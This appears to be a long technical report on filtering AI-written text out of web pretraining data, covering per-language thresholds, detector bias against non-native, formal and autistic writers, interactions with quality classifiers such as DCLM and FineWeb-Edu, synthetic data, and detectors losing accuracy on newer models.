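Most of the AI text that the filter removes is in English, so a larger share of the remaining AI text is in other languages. Non-English pages make up about 27% of the crawl's AI-text pages before filtering and would make up about 46% afterwards, or 37% if the detector's sensitivity on recent non-English pages is 55%. A developer who checked only the English results would miss both this shift and the loss of human-written bilingual pages.

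These averages cover every language except English. Nobody has measured how such a filter affects a multilingual training mix, and the result could be very different for any one language.

### Thresholds for each language

Setting a separate threshold for each language controls false positives, but it requires a lot of human-written text. Ozaman used 391 human passages, so a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate depended on about four of them. Ozaman calculated that the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. By the standard margin-of-error formula for a proportion, estimating a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 9,500 passages per language. Old crawls contain far more than that for large languages, but may not for small ones after a developer removes translations and mislabelled pages.

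Old text also needs checking. Ozaman, a native speaker, reviewed 52 of the human passages that had survived cleaning and found only 33 sound. Twelve were broken or cut off, and five read like machine translation.

A new threshold can't make a detector more sensitive, as the five English-trained detectors show. To improve sensitivity, a developer also needs AI text in the language. In *CEAID*, a benchmark for Central European languages, Macko and Kopal (2025) found that detectors trained on those languages performed best. Ozaman trained a multilingual classifier, mDeBERTa, on Kazakh text from four models. With a calibrated threshold, it caught 98.8% of new passages from those models and flagged 0.8% of human passages. These figures may overstate its accuracy because the human passages were extracts from longer pages, while the AI passages were complete compositions.

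The classifier did worse on text from models built for Kazakh, detecting 47% of the passages from KazLLM and 63% of those from Sherkala. Adding these models' output to the classifier's training data improved detection in some setups and worsened it in another.

A classifier's accuracy can depend as much on script as on language. Kazakhstan is moving from Cyrillic to a Latin alphabet, and when Ozaman converted the AI passages to Latin letters, the same classifier detected none of them. Converting the text back to Cyrillic before scoring raised its sensitivity to 99%. This conversion needs no new training data, but a developer has to know that the language uses both scripts.

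## Non-native writers and other human styles that get flagged

Even within one language, a detector can make more mistakes on some people's writing than on others'. The best-known evidence concerns people who write English as a second language. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven widely used detectors on two sets of human-written essays. One set was 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, taken from a Chinese educational forum. The other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, taken from a public competition in automated grading.

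On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and only two by none.

### The rewording test

Those 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays. Liang and colleagues suspected that learners' narrower choice of words made their writing more predictable, and used ChatGPT to change the vocabulary of both sets.

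| Essays | Instruction to ChatGPT | Flagged before | Flagged after | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | Simplify the word choices, as a non-native speaker might | 5.19% | 56.65% | Fell |
| TOEFL | Make the word choices sound more like a native speaker's | 61.22% | 11.77% | Rose |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because ChatGPT had reworded the American essays, so some of the new flags may have been correct. But ChatGPT had also reworded the TOEFL essays, and the detectors flagged far fewer of them afterwards. Together, the results suggest that these detectors responded more to plain, predictable wording than to a model's involvement. The results don't isolate perplexity as the cause, because ChatGPT may also have fixed grammar and spelling when asked to change the vocabulary.

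The team also looked for the same pattern in professional writing. Among 1,574 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference whose deadline fell before ChatGPT's release, abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity than the others. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the team did not report how often detectors flagged the abstracts.

### Objections to the 2023 study

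Liang and colleagues describe their work as a pilot study with small samples. Chance can't explain the gap, since the margin of error for a single detector is only about ten percentage points with 91 essays. But essays from one Chinese forum may not represent second-language writers in general. The two groups also differed in age, topic and task, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

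Tests of this kind usually compare types of writer. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian text, calls this a recurring limitation because writing conditions can also affect a detector's verdict. A TOEFL essay answers a set question in a format that candidates practise, so some of the gap could come from the exam.

Length is another possible cause. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, replied that the TOEFL essays were few and under 150 words long, and that its own detector showed no such bias on larger collections of longer texts. Ardito, in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023), weighed both accounts and concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to assert a bias, though a bias would be unsurprising in detectors that use perplexity. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*,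 report that Turnitin found a significant gap in texts below its 300-word minimum.

Short texts give noisier scores, which could widen a gap between groups. But length doesn't easily explain the result of the rewording test, since swapping words should leave an essay about as long as before. Turnitin was also describing its own product, which was not one of the seven detectors in the 2023 study.

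### Whether the gap has narrowed

*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same two sets of English essays. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The gap was less than half the 2023 average but still substantial. The TOEFL essays again had lower log-perplexity than the American ones (2.50 against 2.99), but Plagramme's scores barely correlated with log-perplexity, so something else must have caused the errors.

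In Czech, the difference in perplexity was reversed. Essays by non-native speakers had an average log-perplexity of 3.48, compared with 3.19 for essays by native schoolchildren. Misspelt words and wrong endings are hard to predict, and Czech words have many possible endings. Plagramme flagged 2% of the non-native essays and 1% of the native ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance with samples of 100.

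A detector that the team trained seemed biased against non-native writers, since it flagged 47.6% of their essays and 28.4% of the native ones. Then the team noticed that the native essays contained non-breaking spaces, characters that look like ordinary spaces. After they replaced these, the detector flagged 57.6% of the native essays. Websites and text extractors also handle spaces differently, so a similar quirk could create or hide a gap in flag rates between groups of web pages.

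The largest comparison in English, *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025), ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English learners. After adjusting for length, perplexity, gender, ethnicity and economic status, ten detectors were significantly more likely to flag essays by learners, and two were significantly less likely to. Learner status accounted for more than 5% of what the statistical model could explain for only four of those ten.

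If learners' essays get flagged because their wording is predictable, adjusting for perplexity removes part of the effect that matters to a filter, though the adjustment makes sense when looking for bias beyond predictable wording. Without it, the average scores of learners and other students differed by 0.180 for one version of a detector called DeTeCtive, but by only 0.010 for Binoculars and 0.001 for Desklib, the most accurate of the 16 detectors. Pindrop, the security company where the team works, says that more accurate detectors tended to be less biased. It also reports that seven detectors disproportionately flagged non-White learners, while only one disproportionately flagged White learners.

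GPTZero reports that version 5.0 of its detector flagged none of 914 learners' essays from one of the same collections, and none of the 10,402 essays in the whole test. Zero flags in 914 essays is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The company kept these essays out of its training data, but if it trained the detector on other essays from the same collection, the detector would have an advantage on this test that it lacks on web pages.

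Evidence on regional Englishes is thinner. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open detectors on texts that included Singaporean English, African American English and learners' essays. One detector, Desklib, had a recall of 0.77 for learners and 0.85 for other students. If recall here means the share of human texts that the detector labels as human, Desklib wrongly flagged 23% of the learners' essays and 15% of the other students' essays. The paper is unclear on this, since it also describes its precision scores as measuring success at finding AI text. On the same reading, Desklib wrongly flagged 74% of the Singaporean English texts and 80% of the African American English texts, but also 65% of the standard American English texts. Many of the dialect texts were tweets or phone messages, so their length may matter more than their dialect.

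Liang's dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2026), still holds that detectors disadvantage writers of non-dominant varieties, but its chapter on the subject restates the 2023 study. The newer tests support the narrower claim that some detectors still penalise learners, while the gap has shrunk in others and may have vanished in the best commercial ones. Neither Stowe and colleagues nor Basu and colleagues tested Open Pangram, so their results don't settle how a filter built on it would treat learners' English.

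### Formal and formulaic prose

Some newer detectors wrongly flag polished native writing more often than learners' writing. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) compared ten kinds of human text using a detector built on ELECTRA, a small pretrained network. Smirnov set the threshold so that the detector caught 90% of the AI text in a test set similar to its training data.

| Human text | Wrongly flagged |
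|---|---|
| Formal student essays by native speakers | 8.0% |
| Academic papers | 7.1% |
| *New York Times* articles | 0.8% |
| Answers on Reddit | 0.5% |
| Learners' exam essays, African American English, Hinglish | about 0.1% each |

The share of Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) texts that get flagged depends heavily on the detector's threshold. At the default setting, the detector flagged 46.5% of them, but it also flagged 70% of the formal essays.

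Smirnov's explanation is that a supervised detector relies mostly on typicality, meaning how predictable a text is according to the network's internal representation. The network learns what is typical before it is trained to detect AI text. Without that detection training, a simple classifier on top of the network had an AUROC of 0.752 on text from unfamiliar language models, compared with 0.831 for the fully trained detector. When Smirnov compared human and AI texts of equal typicality, the trained detector's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58, close to guessing.

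If a detector recognises the output of new models by its typicality, it will also tend to flag people who write fluent, conventional prose. When set to catch 90% of AI text from unfamiliar models, the ELECTRA detector also flagged 69% of formal human writing from other sources. At a similarly demanding setting, an ELECTRA classifier flagged 46% of essays by language learners.

Smirnov tried several ways to remove the bias, including different training objectives and combinations of detectors. Only training on labelled examples of formal human prose reduced it while preserving accuracy on text from new models. Developers can find plenty of such prose in old web crawls. Larger detectors may also be easier to fix. One built on an 8-billion-parameter model flagged 61% of *New York Times* articles at its default threshold, but only 16% at a threshold that still caught 90% of AI text.

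Other studies report similar mistakes on formulaic academic writing. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, cites a finding that literature-review sections are especially prone to false positives. In the Czech study, a simple word-frequency detector trained on news, fiction and non-fiction flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT. Plagramme flagged only 4%, so a better detector can avoid most of these errors.

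The control crawls don't show a clear penalty for formal prose. Open Pangram, a supervised detector, wrongly flagged .edu pages less often than .com pages, the opposite of what Smirnov's theory might suggest. Binoculars flagged more of the .edu pages, although in Smirnov's tests it did not rank formal human writing as more AI-like than informal writing. Domains are a crude guide to style, since .com includes law firms and newspapers, but the mismatch with Smirnov's findings is a reason not to assume that results on essays hold for web pages.

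### The same manuscript before and after editing

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared detector scores for the same documents before and after professional editing, instead of comparing different groups of writers. They ran thirteen detectors on both versions of 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing service that employs one of the three researchers. Because each document's author and content stayed the same, a change in score should reflect the editing. The table gives results for six of the detectors on the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022.

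| Detector | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| OpenAI RoBERTa | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| LastDE+ | 19.5% | 26.4% |

The levels in this table deserve little weight. Park and colleagues converted most of the raw scores to a scale from 0 to 1 with fixed formulas and flagged everything above 0.5, without checking that this gave a sensible false positive rate. Their formula for log-likelihood flags any text with a log-perplexity below 5, so it would flag even the unreleased Bob Dylan song that Hans and colleagues scored at 3.30.

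Binoculars flagged only 0.1% of the originals, but the formula treats a high ratio as a sign of AI text, whereas the detector normally treats a low ratio as the sign. Unless the team inverted the ratio first, the result is weak evidence of how Binoculars performs.

The same human edits made MAGE and RADAR less likely to flag a document, but made Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ more likely to. Heavier editing generally produced larger shifts in score. MAGE's average score fell by 0.032 in the least edited fifth of documents and by 0.214 in the most edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's shifts.

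Smirnov also found that correcting the grammar of learners' essays raised their AI scores by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the increase for fluent native writing. A filter could therefore keep more of either the rough or the polished second-language writing, depending on the detector. At the settings in the table, MAGE would keep 78% of the unedited manuscripts and 91% of the edited ones, while LastDE+ would keep 80% and 74%. The manuscript study has no native-written manuscripts or AI text for comparison, so it can't show whether non-native authors fare worse than native ones, or whether a detector that flags few of these manuscripts would catch any AI text.

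### Autistic writers

Autistic students and academics have described being falsely accused of using AI, and some suspect their writing style is why. Chambers and Kelley tested this idea on about 60,000 Reddit posts, one per author. They used the detector OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 text, and compared posts from 13 forums for autistic people with posts from 12 general forums that also feature long personal stories.

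The classifier flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on 33,216 posts, each cut to 300 words. The rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. After adjusting for perplexity, sentence length and other features, the odds of a flag were 1.5 times as high for posts from the autism forums. Low perplexity doesn't explain the gap, because those posts had about the same perplexity as the others, or slightly higher.

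Where someone posts is only a rough guide to whether they are autistic. Mislabelled authors would tend to hide a real difference, but the forums also cover different subjects, which could create a false one. Some of the posts date from after ChatGPT's release and may contain AI text. Results from a single 2019 detector are also weak evidence of what a current filter would do.

The kind of text may matter far more than the author's group. OpenAI's detector flagged fewer than 2% of these Reddit posts but over 90% of the manuscripts from the editing service. Part of that difference could come from how the two teams set up the detector, but the two groups of Reddit authors differed by only half a percentage point.

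### From judging an essay to filtering a corpus

A single false flag can be serious for a student. Ardito calculates that an honest student who submits 70 essays has a 50.5% chance of at least one false flag if each essay carries an independent 1% risk. An accused student can respond, and Ardito describes one who proved her innocence with automatically saved drafts. When a filter drops a web page, the writer faces no accusation but never learns of the decision and can't appeal it.

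Losing 1% of human pages at random does a developer little harm, because the remaining pages contain much the same mixture of styles. The harm comes when error rates differ between groups. Suppose a crawl has 90,000 human pages written by group A and 10,000 by group B, and the classifier's false positive rate is 1% for A and 5% for B. The filter keeps 89,100 pages by A and 9,500 by B, so B's share of the human pages falls from 10% to 9.6%. Relative to A, B loses about 4% of its weight (0.95 / 0.99 − 1). The next table applies the same calculation to rates from the studies above, treating their texts as if they were web pages.

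| Study and detector | Group that loses weight | Compared with | False positive rates | Change in relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, average of seven | TOEFL essays | American essays | 61.2% and 5.2% | −59% |
| Al Ali and colleagues, Plagramme | TOEFL essays | American essays | 23.1% and 0% | −23% |
| Smirnov, ELECTRA | Formal native essays | Learners' essays | 8.0% and 0.1% | −8% |
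| Chambers and Kelley, OpenAI's 2019 detector | Posts on autism forums | Posts on general forums | 1.7% and 1.2% | −0.5% |

When one group's odds of being flagged are 1.5 times as high as another's, the difference may be alarming for people accused of using AI, but it lowers the group's weight in a training mix by only half a percent because the filter keeps nearly all of both groups' pages. A detector with high error rates can reduce a group's weight much more, even if the ratio between the groups is smaller.

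Even a small loss can persist when the same filter is run over more crawls, because the detector makes the same kinds of mistake each time. The loss could grow if developers retrain detectors on text that earlier versions classed as human, a feedback loop that Ardito warns could amplify existing bias. It may also be uneven within a group. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had the lowest perplexity, so a filter that made similar mistakes on web pages would remove the plainest second-language writing first.

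Even a filter that detects AI text without error could reduce second-language writers' share of the data. If they use chatbots to polish their English more often than native speakers do, the filter would remove a larger share of their pages, along with the ideas in them. A threshold that spares lightly edited text would reduce this loss.

If developers knew which pages belonged to group B, they could restore its share in the example by giving each of its remaining pages about 4% more weight. But web corpora rarely record a writer's first language. No study appears to have measured how an AI-text filter changes the share of second-language or autistic writing in a real training mix.

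A developer could get a rough estimate from control crawls by comparing false positive rates on English pages from Indian, Nigerian or Singaporean domains with rates on pages from British ones. The comparison would miss the many people in those countries who publish on .com sites, and it would not separate the effect of language from the effects of subject and site design.

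## Quality classifiers that favour AI-like text

A pipeline that contains both a quality classifier and an AI-text classifier can select for and against the same features of style. Two well-known open quality classifiers were trained with data from language models. The DCLM classifier's training examples of good text included AI text, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier was trained on a model's ratings of web pages.

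### How the classifiers learn what good text is

The DCLM classifier comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for comparing ways of building a training set from the same pool of web pages. It uses fastText, a simple, fast program that classifies a text by its words and word pairs. The team trained it on about 400,000 texts, half examples of good text and half random web pages. Of the good examples, 100,000 came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses. The rest were questions from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with its top-voted answer. A page's score is the estimated probability that it belongs with the good examples, and the team kept the top 10% of pages.

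*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes OpenHermes 2.5 as a synthetic dataset. According to teknium's model card for *OpenHermes-7B*, which was trained on an earlier version of the dataset, that version had 242,000 entries, mostly GPT-4 output. About half of the classifier's good examples are therefore largely AI text.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on pages selected using these examples averaged 41.0 across 22 tasks, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score was 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia, and 37.5 when they came from a mix of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the AI-written half of the examples.

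A little algebra shows how this training can raise the scores of AI text. With equal numbers of good examples and web pages, an ideal classifier's score depends on how much more common a given kind of text is among the good examples. Let *A*, *E* and *W* be how common it is in OpenHermes, in the forum posts and on the web:

ratio = ½ × *A*/*W* + ½ × *E*/*W*

score = ratio / (ratio + 1)

Suppose a page's phrasing is ten times as common in OpenHermes as on the web, but a fifth as common in the forum posts as on the web. The ratio is 5.1 and the quality score is 0.84. An ideal AI-text classifier trained to separate OpenHermes from the same web pages would score the page 10/11, or 0.91. Both scores rise with *A*/*W*, but the developer keeps pages with a high quality score and removes pages with a high AI-text score.

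FastText only approximates this ratio, and its training doesn't separate a chatbot's phrasing from the subjects and question-and-answer format of OpenHermes, so a human-written FAQ page might gain as much as chatbot text.

For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 pages from an early 2024 crawl for educational value, on a scale from 0 to 5. The prompt emphasised school-level knowledge so that the model wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model, the FineWeb-Edu classifier, to predict the ratings, rounded its scores to whole numbers and kept pages that scored at least 3. This reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to the 1.3 trillion in FineWeb-Edu.

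Most of the rated pages were probably human-written, so this classifier didn't learn directly from AI examples. It could still favour AI text if Llama gave higher ratings to prose like its own. The team checked the classifier against Llama's ratings of other pages, which can show that it reproduces Llama's ratings well but not whether those ratings are biased.

Meta trained a quality classifier for Llama 3 on scores from Llama 2, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025). For its *GneissWeb* dataset (2025), IBM trained a fastText classifier on 200,000 good examples, of which 190,000 were synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories. The other 10,000 were web pages that a language model had rated highly, and the bad examples were pages it had rated poorly. Since 95% of the good examples are AI text, this classifier is close to an AI-text detector,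 and IBM keeps the documents that score highly.

Some quality filters also use perplexity. One that *DataComp-LM* tested keeps text with low perplexity, which a simple perplexity detector flags as AI-written. The Binoculars detector corrects for how predictable the subject is, so it should conflict less with such a filter.

Quality classifiers don't all select the same pages. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes an NVIDIA corpus, used a 2021 crawl to compare the FineWeb-Edu classifier with one based on DCLM's. Only 368 domains appeared in both classifiers' top 1,000, so a result for one classifier may not hold for the other.

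### How AI text scores

*It's All Training* (2026) provides some evidence that the FineWeb-Edu classifier gives AI text high scores. The paper presents SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models generated from about 58,000 articles, mostly from Wikipedia. The team ran the classifier on 100 English documents from SYNTH and 100 from each of five other corpora.

| Corpus | Main content | Mean educational score | 95% interval |
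|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | AI text based on Wikipedia | 2.23 | 2.10–2.35 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | Selected web pages | 1.72 | 1.56–1.88 |
| FineWiki | Wikipedia | 1.64 | 1.49–1.79 |
| Common Corpus | Openly licensed and public-domain text | 1.49 | 1.36–1.62 |
| FinePDFs | PDF documents | 1.34 | 1.19–1.49 |
| FineWeb | Web pages | 1.21 | 1.09–1.33 |

A modest difference in mean scores can produce a large difference in how many documents pass a threshold. If scores within each corpus are normally distributed, the intervals imply that about 34% of SYNTH documents would score 3 or more after rounding, compared with 13% for FineWiki and 6% for Common Corpus. These percentages are rough. The same method gives 2% for FineWeb, but the real filter kept nearly 9% of its tokens.

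FineWiki is the most useful comparison because SYNTH covers many of the same subjects. But SYNTH rewrites its sources as questions, reasoning and answers, and the team scored all three parts together. A classifier trained to recognise educational text might give a human teacher's worked answers a similar score. The result shows that AI text written to teach can outscore an encyclopedia, but it is weak evidence of how a classifier would score the product descriptions and travel listicles that make up much of the AI text on the web.

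In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared human YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019 with comments that language models wrote on the same videos. Most comments are too short for pretraining filters, so the team joined them into longer documents. They then removed duplicates, the least readable 1% of documents, and documents with unusual tokenization or very high or very low perplexity.

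The human comments and the most varied AI comments, which came from several models each assigned a different aspect of the discussion, survived these steps at the highest rates. Tripto and colleagues then scored the surviving documents with two NVIDIA classifiers. Educational scores were mostly low and similar for human and AI comments. General quality scores were spread more widely for human documents, while those for documents from models without assigned aspects clustered in the middle category.

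When the genre was the same, then, the AI text had no clear advantage in educational score. This suggests that SYNTH scores well because it explains things, rather than because a model wrote it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that learned quality classifiers fail to separate AI text from human writing, which also fits this reading. But the comment study is weak evidence about ordinary web pages, because the models were imitating casual human comments and matching their lengths. It also used neither the DCLM classifier nor the original FineWeb-Edu one.

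Researchers could test this more directly by having models rewrite human-written web pages and comparing the scores of both versions. They could then vary the format and the author separately, for example by scoring human and AI versions of the same question-and-answer page.

### What passes both filters

The combined effect depends on how much more often AI pages pass the quality filter than human pages do. Let *q*<sub>AI</sub> and *q*<sub>human</sub> be the shares of AI and human pages that pass, and let *s* and *f* be the AI-text classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate. If the two classifiers' decisions are independent within each group,

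AI-to-human ratio after both filters = ratio before × (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*) × *q*<sub>AI</sub>/*q*<sub>human</sub>

Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 pages are AI text, and a quality filter keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring pages, of which 450 are AI and 550 are human. AI pages then pass the filter at 1.9 times the rate of human pages. The table combines this hypothetical filter with the 72% sensitivity and 4.5% false positive rate that Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram.

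| Filter | AI pages kept | Human pages kept | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30% |
| AI-text classifier only | 840 | 6,685 | 11% |
| Quality classifier only | 450 | 550 | 45% |
| Both | 126 | 525 | 19% |

The quality classifier partly reverses the effect of the AI-text classifier. If AI pages passed it 3.4 times as often as human pages, the AI share after both filters would be back at 30%. The available evidence doesn't rule this out. By the rough estimates above, SYNTH documents would pass FineWeb-Edu's threshold about 2.6 times as often as Wikipedia articles and five times as often as Common Corpus documents. The comment study suggests a ratio closer to 1, which would leave the AI share at about 11%.

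The decisions may not be independent, either. Smirnov's ELECTRA detector made most of its mistakes on formal prose. If the human pages with high quality scores are mostly formal and explanatory, a detector like that would wrongly remove them at a higher rate than its average error rate. At its 8% error rate for formal essays, it would remove 44 of the 550 human pages in the example instead of 25.

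Applying both filters might remove a heating engineer's polished guide to bleeding a radiator, because it looks too much like AI text to pass the detector, and also the same engineer's grumbling forum post about a faulty valve, because it fails the quality filter. The AI pages that pass both filters would be explanatory ones that the detector misses, perhaps because a person edited them or a newer model wrote them.

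If both filters have a fixed cut-off and score each page independently, their order doesn't change which pages are kept, because a page must pass both. It only affects how much computation the filtering takes. FineWeb-Edu's minimum score of 3 is a fixed cut-off.

The order of the two filters matters when the quality cut-off is a percentage, as in DCLM's top 10%. In the example, running the quality filter first leaves 651 pages after both steps. Running the AI-text classifier first leaves 7,525 pages, and the top 10% of those is about 752. The extra 101 pages have lower quality scores than any page that passes in the other order. A developer can avoid this by measuring the top-10% cut-off once, on a fixed sample, and using that score for every page. Order can also matter if the developer trains the quality classifier on pages that the AI-text classifier has already filtered.

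### Adding AI text on purpose

Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion (30%) are synthetic. A developer might remove AI text from its web data and still add synthetic text like this, because a text's origin doesn't determine how useful it is. An accurate AI-written explanation of photosynthesis is more useful than human-written spam.

Developers generate training text partly because strict quality filters leave too little of it. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and matching that with the filtered dataset FineWeb-Edu would take more than 11 passes over it. A model can rephrase good pages to produce more text from the same sources without repeating them word for word.

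A developer who generates synthetic data also chooses the model, the source material and the instructions. The SYNTH team drew its source passages from chosen articles and varied the type, difficulty and style of the questions. In a fifth of the examples, the correct response was a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so that a model wouldn't learn to answer every question confidently. A developer who finds AI text on the web usually knows none of this and can't check the text against its source.

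*It's All Training* compares three 600-million-parameter models, identical except for their pretraining data, to test SYNTH's usefulness. The one trained on SYNTH averaged 42.2% on 22 multiple-choice tests. The models trained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs scored 26.1% and 25.1%, close to guessing, even after extra training on how to answer. SYNTH itself includes multiple-choice questions, which may explain part of its lead.

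The knowledge in SYNTH was still limited by its sources. When the team asked its largest model questions on 600 Wikipedia subjects outside the source articles, the model declined to answer for 67% of them. Among the checkable facts in its remaining answers, 62% were correct, compared with 82% for subjects that the sources covered. Such synthetic text can present human knowledge in a more useful form, but it doesn't replace the human-written sources.

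Removing web AI text and adding synthetic data can leave a corpus with more AI text than before. In the earlier Open Pangram example, filtering reduced the AI share of English-only pages from 33% to 12.5%. If synthetic data then made up 30% of the final mix, as in Nemotron-CC, the total AI share would be about 39%, treating shares of pages as shares of tokens. But most of that text would be synthetic data of known origin, which the developer could adjust or remove later.

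### How selection effects reach a model

FineWeb-Edu shows that a quality filter can change both a corpus and the models trained on it. Penedo and colleagues grouped samples of pages by topic and found that the filter raised the share of pages about education, history and politics and lowered the share about business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, while those trained on the unfiltered FineWeb were generally better at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. The educational filter therefore made the models worse at predicting some everyday and minority varieties of English, although nobody had designed it to select by dialect.

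Subtler differences in filtering also leave traces. In *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained neural networks to identify which of several web corpora a passage came from. The networks did this far better than people, even though the corpora all came from Common Crawl and had gone through similar steps. The networks could also often identify which corpus a language model had trained on from the text it generated. An AI-text filter could leave a detectable trace in the same way, though that is an inference from these results.

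In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested filters that developers use to remove harmful content from pretraining data. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination. A word filter, for example, can remove a page that discusses a slur along with a page that uses it as an insult. False positives in an AI-text filter could similarly reduce the representation of some groups of writers.

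Filters can select the worse part of a corpus. Penedo and colleagues found an example when they removed duplicates across 96 crawls, starting with the newest. Only a tenth of a 2013 crawl remained, because most of its text also appeared in later crawls. A model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on the text they had removed. The remaining text had more adverts and lists of keywords, since good pages were more likely to have survived into later crawls. Training on both parts revealed the problem, which might not have been clear from inspecting the rules in advance.

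*The Data-Quality Illusion* (Saada et al., 2025) questions whether classifiers like DCLM's measure quality at all. Filtering with such a classifier improved results on downstream tasks, but didn't necessarily make a model better at predicting the high-quality text used as the classifier's examples. The paper's explanation is that the classifier implicitly filters those examples too. It ranks texts by how clearly they differ from ordinary web pages, so the top-scoring pages resemble only the most distinctive examples. In DCLM's case, these could be the passages that sound most like a chatbot, though the study's general result doesn't establish that.

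### The case against filtering

Quality filtering clearly helps at the scale of most published experiments. In one *DataComp-LM* comparison, the fastText filter raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 25.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, to 38.3%. Keeping the top 10% of pages also worked better than keeping the top 15% or 20%. But models of this size in the benchmark trained on only about 140 billion tokens, so even a strict filter left plenty of fresh text.

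*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* argues against filtering when compute is plentiful. A strict filter then forces the developer to repeat the same text many times, while the discarded pages still contain facts and kinds of writing the model could learn from. DCLM's filtered corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens. A developer training on 36 trillion, roughly the number used for the small model Qwen3-0.6B, would have to go through it more than nine times. The unfiltered pool has 240 trillion tokens, although many are duplicates.

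This argument depends on the size of the model as well as the supply of text. *It's All Training* cites an experiment in which mixing one part useful text with seven parts junk cut a model's capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20. A small model may therefore need a filter even when its developer could train on everything. The model's purpose also matters, since a developer building a medical model has less use for discarded celebrity gossip than one building a general assistant.

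Results from old collections such as DCLM-Pool also can't settle whether to remove AI text from new crawls, because those collections probably contain little of it. Leaving poor human writing in an old collection is different from leaving a large and growing share of text from earlier models in a new one.

An AI-text filter used alone also removes much less text than a quality filter. In the earlier example, Open Pangram removed about 27% of recent English-only pages, so a developer who could otherwise train on each page once would need about 1.4 passes over the remaining pages to train on the same amount of text. A quality filter that keeps the top 10% of pages would require ten passes. Using both filters, at the rates in this section's example, would leave 651 of every 10,000 pages and require about 15 passes.

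## How classifiers lose accuracy as models and human writing change

Developers measure a detector's error rates on text from one period and then run the detector on web crawls from another. In between, companies release language models whose output the detector may miss, and people change how they write. New models mostly lower the detector's sensitivity, while changes in human writing can raise its false positive rate.

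### Newer models and older detectors

DeGenTWeb lost accuracy on Wix sites after Wix overhauled its site builder, and it missed 67 of them. According to He and Govindan, the median page on the missed sites had a Binoculars score of 0.97, close to the human average, compared with 0.86 on the Wix sites from 2025. Because the error affects the typical page, combining scores from many pages can't correct it.

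He and Govindan couldn't see what Wix had changed, so they also had nine recent models write seven sites each.

| Model that wrote the sites | Sites missed (90th percentile of trials) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86% |
| MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 | 0–29% |

Each model was tested on seven sites, so a single site changes the rate by 14 percentage points. The models in the last row are also recent, so release date alone doesn't determine whether Binoculars detects a model's text.

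Binoculars probably fails because it scores text by how well Falcon-7B, a model from 2023, predicts the words, and text from the newest models seems to be about as hard for Falcon to predict as human writing. L2D, a detector that has a model rewrite the text, was the best open alternative tested on the new Wix sites, but it still missed 43% of them.

Supervised classifiers can also fail on new models, because many different boundaries can perfectly separate the human and AI texts in a training set, but only some of them classify the next model's output correctly. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) trained small classifiers on scientific abstracts, each using AI text from one model. A classifier almost always caught more than 89% of new text from the model it had trained on, but one trained on text from Llama 3.3 70B caught only 55% of the text from gpt-oss-120b.

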